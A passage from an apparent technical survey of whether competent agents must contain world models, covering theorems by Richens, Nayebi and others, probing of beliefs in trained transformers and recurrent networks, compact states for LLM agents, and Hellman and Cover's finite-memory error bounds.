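A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or in the next step. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof uses only n of these goals for each transition probability.

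These goals force the agent to choose between two incompatible plans. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7, and the agent has to pull it ten times. If it first presses a red button, it succeeds only if the hatch opens at most r times. If it first presses a blue button, it succeeds only if the hatch opens more than r times. The best choice depends on r:

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best button |
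| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

An observer who doesn't know the probability can give the agent the goal for each value of r and watch for the switch from blue to red. An optimal agent switches at r = 7 only if the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. An agent that only has to achieve half the best possible chance of success could press either button at r = 6 and r = 7, so the observer can't estimate the probability as precisely from its choices.

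More pulls give a better estimate. Over n pulls, the number of openings typically varies by an amount proportional to √n. An imperfect agent can therefore confuse the two plans over a range of r that also grows as √n, and dividing by n gives an error of order 1/√n. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of a transition probability P has an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

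For P = 0.7 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.032 at depth 401. For an agent with only a quarter of the best possible chance of success, it is still at most 0.065 at depth 401. Even an agent that usually fails at long tasks therefore needs accurate knowledge to succeed as often as it does. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the limit at depth 401 is about 0.002, which is larger than P, so the agent may have missed the transition entirely.

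The result does not hold for agents that only look one step ahead. To reach a given state in the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues construct an optimal agent of this kind whose policy is consistent with every value of a transition probability from 0 to 1.

They also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. The test world had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

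The model recovered here contains less than the causal model in the 2024 theorem. If a state consists of two variables that change together, the transition probabilities usually don't show whether one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal without this knowledge, but may need it if someone intervenes on one of the variables.

A world model in this sense is fixed knowledge of how the world works, whereas an internal state changes as observations come in. The agent sees the current state of the world, so it needs memory only to track its progress towards the goal. The theorem therefore shows what a general agent's policy must encode, but not what the agent must remember about a world it can't fully see.

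*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to random policies, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so it could meet the requirement without any knowledge if δ were one half or more. Cifuentes also obtained an error of order log n / n from goals that combine only two sub-goals. The extension covers partially observed worlds, but the goals still concern things the agent can fully observe.

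### Bets on tests

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses memory directly. The agent acts in a POMDP, and its tasks are bets on tests of the kind used in predictive state representations. A test can count several observation sequences as success. The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, the test's actions are carried out, and the agent wins if its bet was right.

Suppose the more likely answer has probability ½ + m, where m is the margin, and the agent bets the wrong way with probability w. It then wins with probability

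(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

The best possible chance is ½ + m. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of this chance that the agent loses:

regret = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Low regret limits how often the agent can bet the wrong way. In the box, after a single reading of 1, the next reading is also 1 with probability 0.68 if the agent holds the bit. The margin over 0.5 is 0.18, and the regret is 0.529w, where w is the probability that the agent bets the wrong way. An agent with a regret of 0.05 on this bet chooses wrongly at most 9.4% of the time. If the margin were 0.01, an agent could bet the wrong way every time and have a regret of only 0.039.

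Nayebi assumes only that this regret is low on average over histories and tests, whereas Richens and colleagues limit it for every goal. Suppose half of all bets have a margin of at least 0.18 and the average regret is 0.05. The agent then bets the wrong way on at most 19% of the bets with such a margin. Low regret shows knowledge only if the tests include some that probably succeed and some that probably fail. Otherwise an agent could do well by always betting yes, much as the shutters kept the room at a steady temperature.

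### Histories that a competent agent must keep apart

Suppose the agent bets using only its memory, and its memory is the same after two different histories. If some test probably succeeds after the first history and probably fails after the second, the agent cannot reliably bet correctly after both. If it makes the wrong bet with probability w after the first, it makes the wrong bet with probability 1 − w after the second, so averaged over the two histories it bets wrong half the time.

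Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem turns this into a lower limit on regret. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn test expose such a merger, with a margin of at least γ on both sides. Then

average regret ≥ q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

Suppose an agent in the box merges the histories "1" and "0" and bets on whether the next reading will be a 1. The probability of a 1 is 0.68 after "1" and 0.32 after "0". If the two histories are equally common, the agent wins 50% of its bets on average, whatever its strategy. An agent that kept them apart could win 68%. The merging agent's regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.68 = 0.265, which matches the formula for q = 1 and γ = 0.18.

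Nayebi states the theorem for histories that end in the same observation, so that the agent can't distinguish them by that observation alone. The proof doesn't use this condition, but some pairs of histories in the box meet it. For example, the records (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both end in 0, but the probability that the next reading is a 1 is 0.68 after the first and 0.32 after the second. Merging them results in the same loss of 0.265.

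The regret falls if few tests distinguish the merged states. If nine bets in ten concern a reading taken just after a reset, where both answers are equally likely, q is 0.1 and the regret is only about 0.026. The regret also falls as the margin shrinks. An agent that merges d = 1 with d = 3 has no regret on bets about the next reading, because a 1 is more likely in both cases. The probability of three ones in a row is 0.411 for d = 1 and 0.504 for d = 3, so the better bet differs, but an agent that always bets against three ones has an average regret of only 0.008.

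Nayebi's result quantifies the regret an agent incurs by treating two histories as the same, which Wentworth's argument did not do. The agent must keep two histories apart only if merging them would cause more regret on its tasks than it can tolerate.

### From bets to probabilities

An even bet shows which answer the agent considers more likely, but not how likely. In the hatch example, an observer could find the probability by asking about many independent pulls, using r as an adjustable threshold, but this method doesn't work for some hidden facts.

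Nayebi gives an example in which the world starts in one of two hidden states, the first with probability r > 1/2 and the second with probability 1 − r. Every later observation is 0 if the world started in the first state and 1 if it started in the second, whatever the agent does. A test can therefore distinguish only between a run of zeros and a run of ones. The best bet is yes if the test counts a run of zeros as success, and no otherwise. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so an optimal agent makes identical bets in the two worlds even though their predictive states differ, and no procedure can recover r from those bets.

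The problem goes away if the agent chooses between a bet that pays a prize when the test succeeds and a lottery that pays the same prize with a known probability λ. An optimal agent bets on the test if the test's probability is higher than λ. With K evenly spaced values of λ, the share of choices in which the agent bets on the test estimates the test's probability. For K = 10, the lotteries have probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the box with d = 1, the next-reading test has probability 0.68, so an optimal agent prefers it to seven of these lotteries and the estimate is 0.7. With d = 3, the test has probability 0.791, so the agent prefers it to eight of them and the estimate is 0.8.

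For an agent that makes mistakes, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of these estimates is at most

2 × average regret + 1 / (4K²)

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the typical error is at most about 0.07. With a single lottery at one half, the formula allows an error of 0.5 even for an optimal agent, because even bets do not reveal probabilities.

In a world with a linear predictive state, these bets can reveal how predictions change as well as what they are. In the box, H1 and H0 can serve as the core tests. Bets on them give probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32 after the history "1", and 0.32 and 0.68 after "0". Further bets show that the probability of two ones in a row (H1H1) is 0.52 after "1" and 0.16 after "0". The only weights on H1 and H0 that fit these numbers are 0.84 and −0.16, and they give the probability of H1H1 after every history. Nayebi shows that the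 same calculation gives approximately correct weights when the agent's regret is small enough, although errors grow if the chosen histories give nearly the same predictions.

### When two agents must have the same memory

If competence determines which histories an agent must separate, two competent agents should have similar memories. Nayebi proves this under strict conditions. After any history, the tests can be grouped into those on which the agent should confidently bet yes, those on which it should confidently bet no, and those too close to call. The proof assumes that both agents can make their regret arbitrarily small, and that neither separates histories with the same grouping. It also assumes that whenever two histories have different groupings, some test calls for a confident yes after one and a confident no after the other. Under these assumptions, both memories divide the histories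 in the same way and differ only in the names of their states.

In the short form of the box, suppose two such agents bet after their third reading on whether another reading would be a 1. Each ends up with two states, one for more ones and one for more zeros. They divide the histories in the same way, but much more coarsely than the belief state does, since neither distinguishes d = 1 from d = 3.

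To see why the last condition matters, suppose the agents bet after two readings instead, when d is 2, 0 or −2. The bet is even when d = 0, so no confident bet separates that case from either of the others. One agent can merge it with d = 2 and the other with d = −2, and neither incurs regret. Their memories are equally small but are not relabellings of each other. The tied history plays the same role as history B in the example of the knock at the door.

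Nayebi also treats memory as any function of the history, without requiring that the agent be able to update it. The theorem can therefore underestimate the memory an actual agent needs, such as the three states after the second reading in the box.

### What one reward function requires

These theorems get much of their strength from the number of tasks. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much an agent must know to be optimal for a single reward function. The agent sees the state of the world, follows a deterministic policy and receives rewards that depend only on the state. For n states and m actions, its optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

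In a world with one good state and one bad state, and two actions in each, an optimal agent picks whichever action is more likely to lead to the good state. An observer who knows nothing about the world learns 2 bits from the agent's policy, one for the better action in each state. The observer doesn't learn any of the probabilities.

The general proof uses the same symmetry. Harwood and colleagues assume that, before seeing the policy, the observer considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their actions wherever they differ turns every world in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equally large share of possible worlds. There are mⁿ policies, and almost every world has only one optimal policy, so seeing the optimal policy reduces the range of possible worlds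 by a factor of mⁿ, which gives n log m bits. The result holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, and for discounted, finite-horizon and long-run average rewards.

In a world the size of Richens and colleagues' test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Describing an arbitrary world of that size takes 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that is optimal for one reward must reflect some facts about its world, but far fewer than a model would need to predict what happens under any plan. The 46-bit figure also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who already knew the best action in each state would learn nothing from the policy.

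### Are the tasks too convenient?

The difference between 46 bits and a full model raises the objection that the agent needs a predictive state only because the theorists chose tasks that test for one. Nayebi's bets almost directly require predictions, so it is hardly surprising that an agent that can choose correctly between a test and a lottery at every threshold can also predict the test. Harwood and colleagues similarly object that the goals Richens and colleagues use are unnatural.

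Nayebi accepts that necessity is relative to the tasks, and the theorems give weaker limits for tasks that are rarely tested. Suppose the average regret is 0.01 and a group of tasks makes up half of all tests. Within that group, mergers with a margin of at least 0.18 can affect at most about 7.6% of the draws of histories and tests. If the group makes up only 1% of the tests, the limit is above 100%, so the agent may ignore everything those tasks depend on.

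Richens and colleagues reply that many other sets of tasks would probably lead to the same conclusion. Ordinary tasks sometimes involve the same kind of choice. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer, and must judge which is more likely to work. But one such choice shows an observer only which of the two probabilities is higher. The observer needs many variations of the choice to determine either probability precisely, and it is an open question how many of these variations an agent's normal work would include.

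An agent can therefore be competent without a predictive state, as the objection claims. The agent that bets at even odds after three readings does its job as well as possible and never needs to know how sure it is. But as an agent becomes competent at more varied tasks, it has to make more of the distinctions that a predictive state makes, and if its tasks include bets at all odds on every test, it has to make all of them.

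### A model in the policy or in the agent?

Even when an observer can extract a model from a policy, the agent may not contain anything that resembles one. Part of the difficulty is that the term "world model" is ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for many different things, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

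Levine points out that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model. Richens and colleagues likewise claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could consist of a table that lists the right first button for each of their either-or goals and a routine that carries out the chosen plan. The extraction method would recover accurate transition probabilities from this agent, although no entry in the table is a probability. In their test world, the table would need about 100,000 entries for goals with 50 thresholds. A table for every possible goal would be far too large to build, so an agent that can handle them all must use something more compact. This makes an internal model more plausible but does not prove that there is one.

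The extracted model also describes the world as it is, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover the agent's own model of the world if the agent acts competently according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model.

This objection applies less to the no-aliasing theorem, which requires the agent's memory to differ after two histories, whatever form that memory takes. An agent whose memory is the same after "1" and "0" loses about a quarter of the bets it could have won on the next reading, whether it is a neural network or a lookup table. To avoid the loss, it could store a probability, a tally or the complete list of readings. All three allow the same bets, so an observer who sees only the agent's choices can't tell which it uses.

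## What trained networks keep in memory

If an agent is a neural network, researchers can inspect its activations as well as its choices. They can try to calculate a belief from the activations, or overwrite some of them and see how the output changes. The earlier experiments mostly used the first method.

### Beliefs in a network that only predicts

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on symbols from small artificial sources with known hidden states. One source, Mess3, resembles a box with three values and no actions. At each step its hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. The source then emits a letter that names the current state with probability 0.85. An observer who sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to maintain a belief over the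 three states. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle.

The transformer had four layers, read up to ten letters and learned only to predict the next one. At each position in the text, it passed a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer added to it. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to look for weighted sums of the 64 numbers that matched it. The beliefs they recovered from the last layer reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the sequences and applied it to the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

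Experiments on Mess3 can't show whether a network stores more than it needs to predict the next letter. The source has three states and three letters, and the next-letter probabilities and the belief about the current state determine each other. Any network that predicts the next letter well therefore contains the belief in some form.

A second source avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer has to remember it to predict the third. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the source's state, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in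 those measurements (an R² of 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for only 31%.

The regression could recover these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from the last layer or any other single layer. The last layer only has to produce the next prediction, so distinctions that don't affect that prediction can disappear by that layer.

Training only to predict the next symbol can thus produce a state that separates histories by their whole futures, as the predictive view would suggest. But a transformer can go back to its earlier inputs, so the belief in its residual stream is calculated from that record and is not the only thing it carries forward. Accurate prediction also does not require a belief that linear regression can recover. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with weights set by hand by Goldstein, which predicts the three-bit source perfectly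 without such a belief. They also cite work by Pepper that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which do have to carry everything forward. Their own experiments did not test whether the networks update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Beliefs in a network that acts

Those sources emit the same symbols whatever the network predicts, and the training rewards every improvement in prediction. An agent trained on reward has no direct incentive to predict its observations. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) examines what such agents store. In one task, a sign at the start of a maze shows which way the treasure lies. The agent then walks down a 50-step corridor and turns left or right at the end.

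Researchers trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning. At intervals, they estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the correct belief, which is how many bits one reveals about the other. One task was a maze with 102 states before the end, so a network could store at most 6.67 bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the highest possible reward. Information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.53 in a corridor twice as long, and between 0.55 and 0.60 in a maze with random movements and on two simulated mountain walks.

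The maze itself requires fewer than 5 bits, because the best policy only has to remember the sign, which takes one bit if the agent can recognise the end of the corridor. The other 5.67 bits give the agent's position. Position matters in Q-learning because each step of delay reduces the value of the treasure by 2%. The best action is worth about 1.5 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the end, so the Q* grouping separates positions that the π* grouping could merge. Lambrechts and colleagues likewise note that estimating action values generally requires a richer state than acting well. A trained network's memory therefore depends on what it is trained to calculate as well as on the task.

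They also added variables that wandered at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. Over training, the networks' memory came to contain more information about the maze and less about these variables, as the reward-based view would predict. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. But with four such variables, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. Unlike the training in Li and colleagues' experiments, this training didn't penalise storage.

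Mutual information also can't distinguish a memory that contains only the belief from one that contains the whole history, because both would score equally high.

### Comparing a network with an ideal agent

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared the memory of trained recurrent networks with that of the best possible agents, looking at both what it contains and how it changes. They trained the networks on many short, random tasks, and each network had to adapt to a new task within 20 steps. Ten types of task involved predicting the next observation, and four involved choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers could calculate the best possible agent for each type. When the machines either pay or don't, that agent needs to remember only how many times each machine has paid and how many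 times it hasn't. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like these ideal agents.

One machine simulates another if each state of the second corresponds to a state of the first in a way that preserves every transition and output. The researchers trained a small network to find such a correspondence between the ideal agent and the trained one, in both directions. The small network can translate the trained agent's memory into the ideal agent's counts only if the memory determines the counts, which tests whether the memory holds enough information. It can translate the counts into the memory only if histories with the same counts leave the trained agent in the same state, which tests whether the memory holds anything beyond the counts.

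The errors were low on almost all tasks. However, the researchers had first reduced each network's memory to the few directions along which it varied most, keeping as many directions as the ideal state had dimensions. Those directions explained much of the variation, but the test would have missed any surplus information in the discarded ones.

More seriously, the states often matched no better after training than before. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because even a recurrent network with random weights mixes past inputs into its memory, and a flexible enough translation can extract the counts from that mixture. A successful translation therefore shows little about what the network has learned unless the outputs match too. An untrained network fails that part of the test because it doesn't make the ideal agent's choices.

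How closely a trained agent matches an ideal Bayesian agent also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that make agents, unlike Bayes-optimal ones, sensitive to risk and to situations in which they lack knowledge.

### Extracting a finite machine

Another approach is to replace a network's memory with a smaller one and check whether the agent still works. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained a second network to compress a trained recurrent policy's memory into a code whose units could only be −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the memory from that code. They then inserted this network into the policy, so everything the policy carried from one step to the next passed through the code. They compressed the observations in the same way. Finally, they recorded which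 codes followed which to build a finite-state machine, and used a standard algorithm to merge states that behaved alike.

The first tests used tasks with a known answer. A hidden mode changes over time, and the agent has to choose the matching action. In one version, the current observation is enough to identify the mode. In another, the observations give no information about the mode, so the agent has to count steps. A third version requires both. After further training where necessary, the compressed policies were perfect in every case but one, which scored 98%.

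Some of the machines for six Atari games were surprisingly small. A perfect policy for Pong needed three memory states and ten kinds of observation. In some games the policy made no real use of its memory, and in others it followed a fixed routine that didn't really depend on its observations.

These machines describe particular policies. In the type of machine that Koul and colleagues used, the state alone determines the action, so the three-state Pong policy chose among at most three actions. Three states would not be enough to predict the game under arbitrary play. Because the machines come from recorded games, several different ones may be equally small, as with Paull and Unger's circuits.

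Some of the same researchers later questioned the merging step. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging could combine states with different meanings and so obscure how a policy worked. Such mergers are correct on the behavioural view, but they can hide distinctions that the network makes. The researchers instead started from the unmerged machine and made only simplifications that preserved the policy's key decision points, testing this on seven Atari games and three control tasks.

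### Reading a belief and replacing it

A network may not use a belief that researchers can read from it. The direct test is to replace the belief and see whether the output changes as it should. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beliefs in Feedback* with transformers that observed two interacting agents.

Call the agents T and U. Each agent's actions are the other's observations. The transformer receives the actions of both but not their memories. Suppose its beliefs about the two memories are independent at the start. After U acts and T responds, the new belief about T's memory depends only on the old one, U's action and T's response. The same holds for U, so the two beliefs remain independent. An observer can therefore store a separate belief about each agent's memory instead of a probability for every combination of the two.

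Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any stream of paired symbols could have come from two agents in such a loop. Being able to split a process this way is therefore no evidence that it contains two real agents. The split saves memory only if the parts are small.

In the main experiment, T was a version of Mess3 with three memory states, and U had two memory states and two actions. The transformer had to predict their actions in pairs, so it also had to track which action U had chosen but not yet shown, giving four combinations of memory state and chosen action for U. A joint belief about T and U would take 3 × 4 − 1 = 11 numbers, while separate beliefs would take 2 + 3 = 5. The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers, and it learned from sequences of eight pairs.

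Linear regression recovered both beliefs from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992 on new sequences. But when the researchers swapped the agents' roles, R² was already at least 0.83 before any training, so a high R² alone would not have shown that the network had learned to form beliefs. Training did reduce the remaining error by a factor of 40 or more.

The researchers then replaced the last layer's belief about one agent with one from an unrelated sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the network calculates its output from the belief.

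Writing a belief into the network required a second regression, fitted to predict the activations from the beliefs. Reversing the regression that had read the belief was not enough, because that regression sometimes relied on small variations in the activations that mirrored the belief but had little effect on the output. The directions used for reading and for writing barely overlapped. A network can therefore contain an accurate copy of a belief that it hardly uses.

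The edits worked less well when a different two-state source replaced U. They closed 74% of the gap for T and 90% for the new source. With the roles swapped, editing the new source closed 69%, and editing its partner moved the predictions 41% further from the target than no edit. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why. The edits changed only the last layer at the last position, so they tested whether the belief determines the next prediction, but not whether the network would carry the new belief forward and update it correctly.

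### How the state grows with the number of agents

Storing beliefs separately matters more as the number of agents grows. In another experiment, two to five agents sat in a ring, each passing its output to the next. Each agent has nine combinations of memory and pending action, so separate beliefs take 8 numbers per agent, while a joint belief over N agents takes 9ᴺ − 1. The researchers counted how many independent directions it took to account for 95% of the variation in the last layer, and compared this with the number a joint belief would require.

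| Agents | Numbers in separate beliefs | Numbers in a joint belief | Directions needed for 95% of the variation in joint beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

The trained networks used between 2.5 and 11 times fewer directions than the number in the last column, and their count was always within one of the number that separate beliefs would need. Lack of space doesn't explain the result, although the joint version with five agents would not have fitted in the residual stream's 120 numbers. With three agents, the count stayed about the same when the researchers varied the stream's width from 60 to 240. They also cite *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), in which Shai and colleagues reported a similar separation for processes that don't influence each other.

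The saving depends on the observer seeing both agents' actions. Suppose U chooses 0 or 1 at even odds and T copies the choice into its memory. An observer who can't see U's action is unsure of both the choice and the copy but knows that they match. Storing a separate 50% belief about each would lose this information, so the observer has to store a joint belief.

Hiding part of the stream can therefore enlarge the state an observer needs. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents that had five memory states each. When the observer saw both agents' actions, the correct beliefs varied along 8 main directions. In the pair they analysed in detail, the number rose to 22 when they hid either agent's actions. They then trained 15 transformers on five random versions of the process. The networks that saw everything used 16 directions on average, and those that saw only one agent used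 27 or 28. The network with less information used more directions in all ten comparisons, though in one the difference was only two. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the directions that accounted for 80% of the variation.

Even the networks that saw everything used twice as many directions as the beliefs required. They predicted almost as well as possible, so their state was sufficient for the task, but these counts are not evidence that it was minimal.

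### Good predictions from an incoherent state

The networks in these experiments were small and came very close to the best possible predictions. A network that predicts well but not near-optimally may lack a coherent state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested models for coherence with measures based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. According to Ehrlich and colleagues' summary, models that pass the standard tests for a world model can still hold incoherent states.

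By the theorem's standard, a model should allow the same continuations after two histories if and only if both lead to the same state of the world. A model can fail this standard and still pass a test that checks only the next step.

Suppose a log records people entering and leaving a room that holds up to 100. The room starts with 50 people, and entries and exits are equally likely unless it is full or empty. The room almost never fills up or empties during the first 100 events, so a model that keeps no count and always predicts even odds would look almost perfect. But an exact predictor needs 101 states, one for each possible number of people in the room. The difference appears in predictions of several events in a row. Six straight entries are possible with 94 people in the room but impossible with 95, and the model gives them the same probability in both cases.

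Pereira and Zuidema (2026), cited by Ehrlich and colleagues, found that transformers can encode an accurate model of a problem but fail to maintain it as they reason step by step. Putting the earlier representation back into the network partly restored its performance. Reading a network's belief at a single moment can't reveal this failure, because it doesn't show whether the network can keep the belief up to date.

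### Compact states for language-model agents

Agents built from large language models usually add every action and observation to a growing text, without summarising it, and reread the whole text before each step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, asked how much of this text an agent needs. They gave the model an explicit state and discarded the rest of the text, instead of looking for a state inside the model.

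The state is the output of a short Python program that combines the old state, the last action and the new observation, so it meets the updating condition by design. The researchers searched for a good program by having a language model propose changes to earlier ones and running the agent with each new version. A program qualified if the agent kept at least 90% of the success it had with the full history. Among qualifying programs, the search favored those that gave the agent less text to read. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed the same throughout.

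Chittepu and colleagues considered requiring the agent to choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as before, or to succeed exactly as often. Since many tasks have several good solutions, they only limited how far its success rate could fall. They proved that relaxing the standard in this way could never increase the size of the smallest state that meets it.

They tested the programs on new instances of six kinds of household task (ALFWorld) and four kinds of science task (ScienceWorld), all played through text. Some of the results were:

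| Task | Success with full history | Success with compact state | Change in text read per step | Contents of the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put an object somewhere | 0.99 | 0.96 | −71% | Location, target, places searched, stage of the task |
| Clean an object first | 0.70 | 0.73 | −53% | Similar, plus which objects are clean |
| Classify living things | 0.44 | 0.46 | −57% | Objects, their locations, recent facts |
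| Place two objects | 0.92 | 0.89 | −7% | The last 40 steps |
| Study forces | 0.64 | 0.69 | +5% | The last 40 steps |

Across all 254 test instances and three runs, the agents succeeded 81.9% of the time with the compact state and 80.2% with the full history, a difference well within what chance could produce. The state's contents mattered as well as its length, since an agent that read only its most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the compact state, succeeded 71.9% of the time.

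The reduction in text grows with the length of the task. In BabyAI, where an agent explores nine rooms for up to 576 steps, the compact state cut the average amount of text by 95%. The program tracked the agent's heading, its position and where it had last seen the target. The full history reached about 27,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the step limit, while the agent with the compact state never read much more than 250.

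ACON, a rival method in which a language model writes summaries, cut the text by 64% on the task of heating an object and putting it somewhere, but the success rate fell from 0.74 to 0.25. Failed attempts can also make a method seem to need less text, because they sometimes end early. State sizes are therefore worth comparing only between agents that succeed about equally often.

The researchers hid one group of entries at a time to find out which parts of the state the agent used. Hiding the record of progress reduced success by 36 percentage points, and hiding the record of places already searched reduced it by 29. The agent's written reasoning was a poor guide to what it needed. In the cleaning task, it never mentioned the entries that recorded which objects were clean. Without them, its success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.04 because it kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

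Hiding the entries that described the goal had no measurable effect, because the agent's instructions already contained the goal. The states were therefore not minimal, and Chittepu and colleagues don't claim they were. Their search covered only a limited number of programs and returned the best of them.

A state that is sufficient for one agent may omit something another needs. When a different model, Qwen-3.5, used the household programs unchanged, its overall success was about the same as with the full history. But its success at examining an object under a lamp fell from 0.95 to 0.84, while the original agent's success on that task did not decline.

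## What changes when memory is limited

An exact minimal state often needs more memory than any agent has. The long form of the box has infinitely many causal states, and no physical agent can keep a tally that grows without limit. The practical problem is how well an agent can do with a fixed number of memory states, and what it should use them for.

### The lowest error for a given memory

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, solved this problem exactly for an agent that has to tell two hypotheses apart. In the box, suppose the bit never changes and the agent takes readings forever, guessing the bit after each one. It has m memory states and a fixed rule, possibly random, for moving between them. With unlimited memory, its error would fall to zero. With m states, its long-run error can't be lower than

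1 / (1 + 4ᵐ⁻¹)

The proof uses a ratio for each memory state, which is the share of time the agent spends there when the bit is 1 divided by the share when the bit is 0. The states are listed in increasing order of this ratio, and the main step is to show that each ratio is at most 16 times the one before it.

A line between two neighbours in the list, with ratios λ and λ′, separates states with a ratio of at most λ from states with a ratio of at least λ′. In the long run, the agent crosses this line upwards as often as downwards, whichever value the bit has. Upward crossings start from the lower states, and no reading is more than four times as likely when the bit is 1 as when it is 0, so upward crossings are at most 4λ times as frequent when the bit is 1. Downward crossings start from the upper states, and every reading is at least a quarter as likely when the bit is 1, so downward crossings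 are at least λ′/4 times as frequent. Since upward and downward crossings are equally frequent for each value of the bit, λ′/4 ≤ 4λ, which means λ′ ≤ 16λ.

With m states, the highest ratio is therefore at most 16ᵐ⁻¹ times the lowest. Suppose the agent errs with probability e whether the bit is 0 or 1. It guesses 1 for a fraction 1 − e of the time when the bit is 1 and a fraction e when the bit is 0, so some state in which it guesses 1 has a ratio of at least (1 − e)/e. By the same reasoning, some state in which it guesses 0 has a ratio of at most e/(1 − e). So ((1 − e)/e)² can't exceed 16ᵐ⁻¹, and solving for e gives the limit. For other pairs of hypotheses, the 16 becomes the largest likelihood ratio of any observation divided by the smallest.

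In the box example, an agent with m states can be at most as sure in the long run as someone whose readings show a lead of m − 1. With three states, that limit is a belief of 0.941, or an error of 0.059.

An obvious way to use the states is as a counter that goes up after a 1, goes down after a 0 and stays put when it reaches either end. It falls well short of the limit:

| Memory states | Lowest possible long-run error | Error of the plain counter |
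| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.015 |

Hellman and Cover improved on the counter by having the agent leave an end state only with a small probability δ when it gets a contrary reading. Take three states and suppose the bit is 1. From the middle, the agent goes to the correct end four times as often as to the wrong one. Each visit there also lasts four times as long on average, because contrary readings are a quarter as common. The agent therefore spends 16 times as long at the correct end as at the wrong one. As δ shrinks, the time spent in the middle becomes negligible and the error approaches 1/17, or about 0.059.

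The error falls toward a limit as δ shrinks but never reaches it, so there is no best three-state agent. With δ = 0.01 the error is 0.060, but with δ = 0 the agent stays forever at whichever end it reaches first, and its error is 0.2. A small δ also makes the agent slow to correct a mistake. With δ = 0.01, an agent at the wrong end takes about 125 readings on average to leave it.

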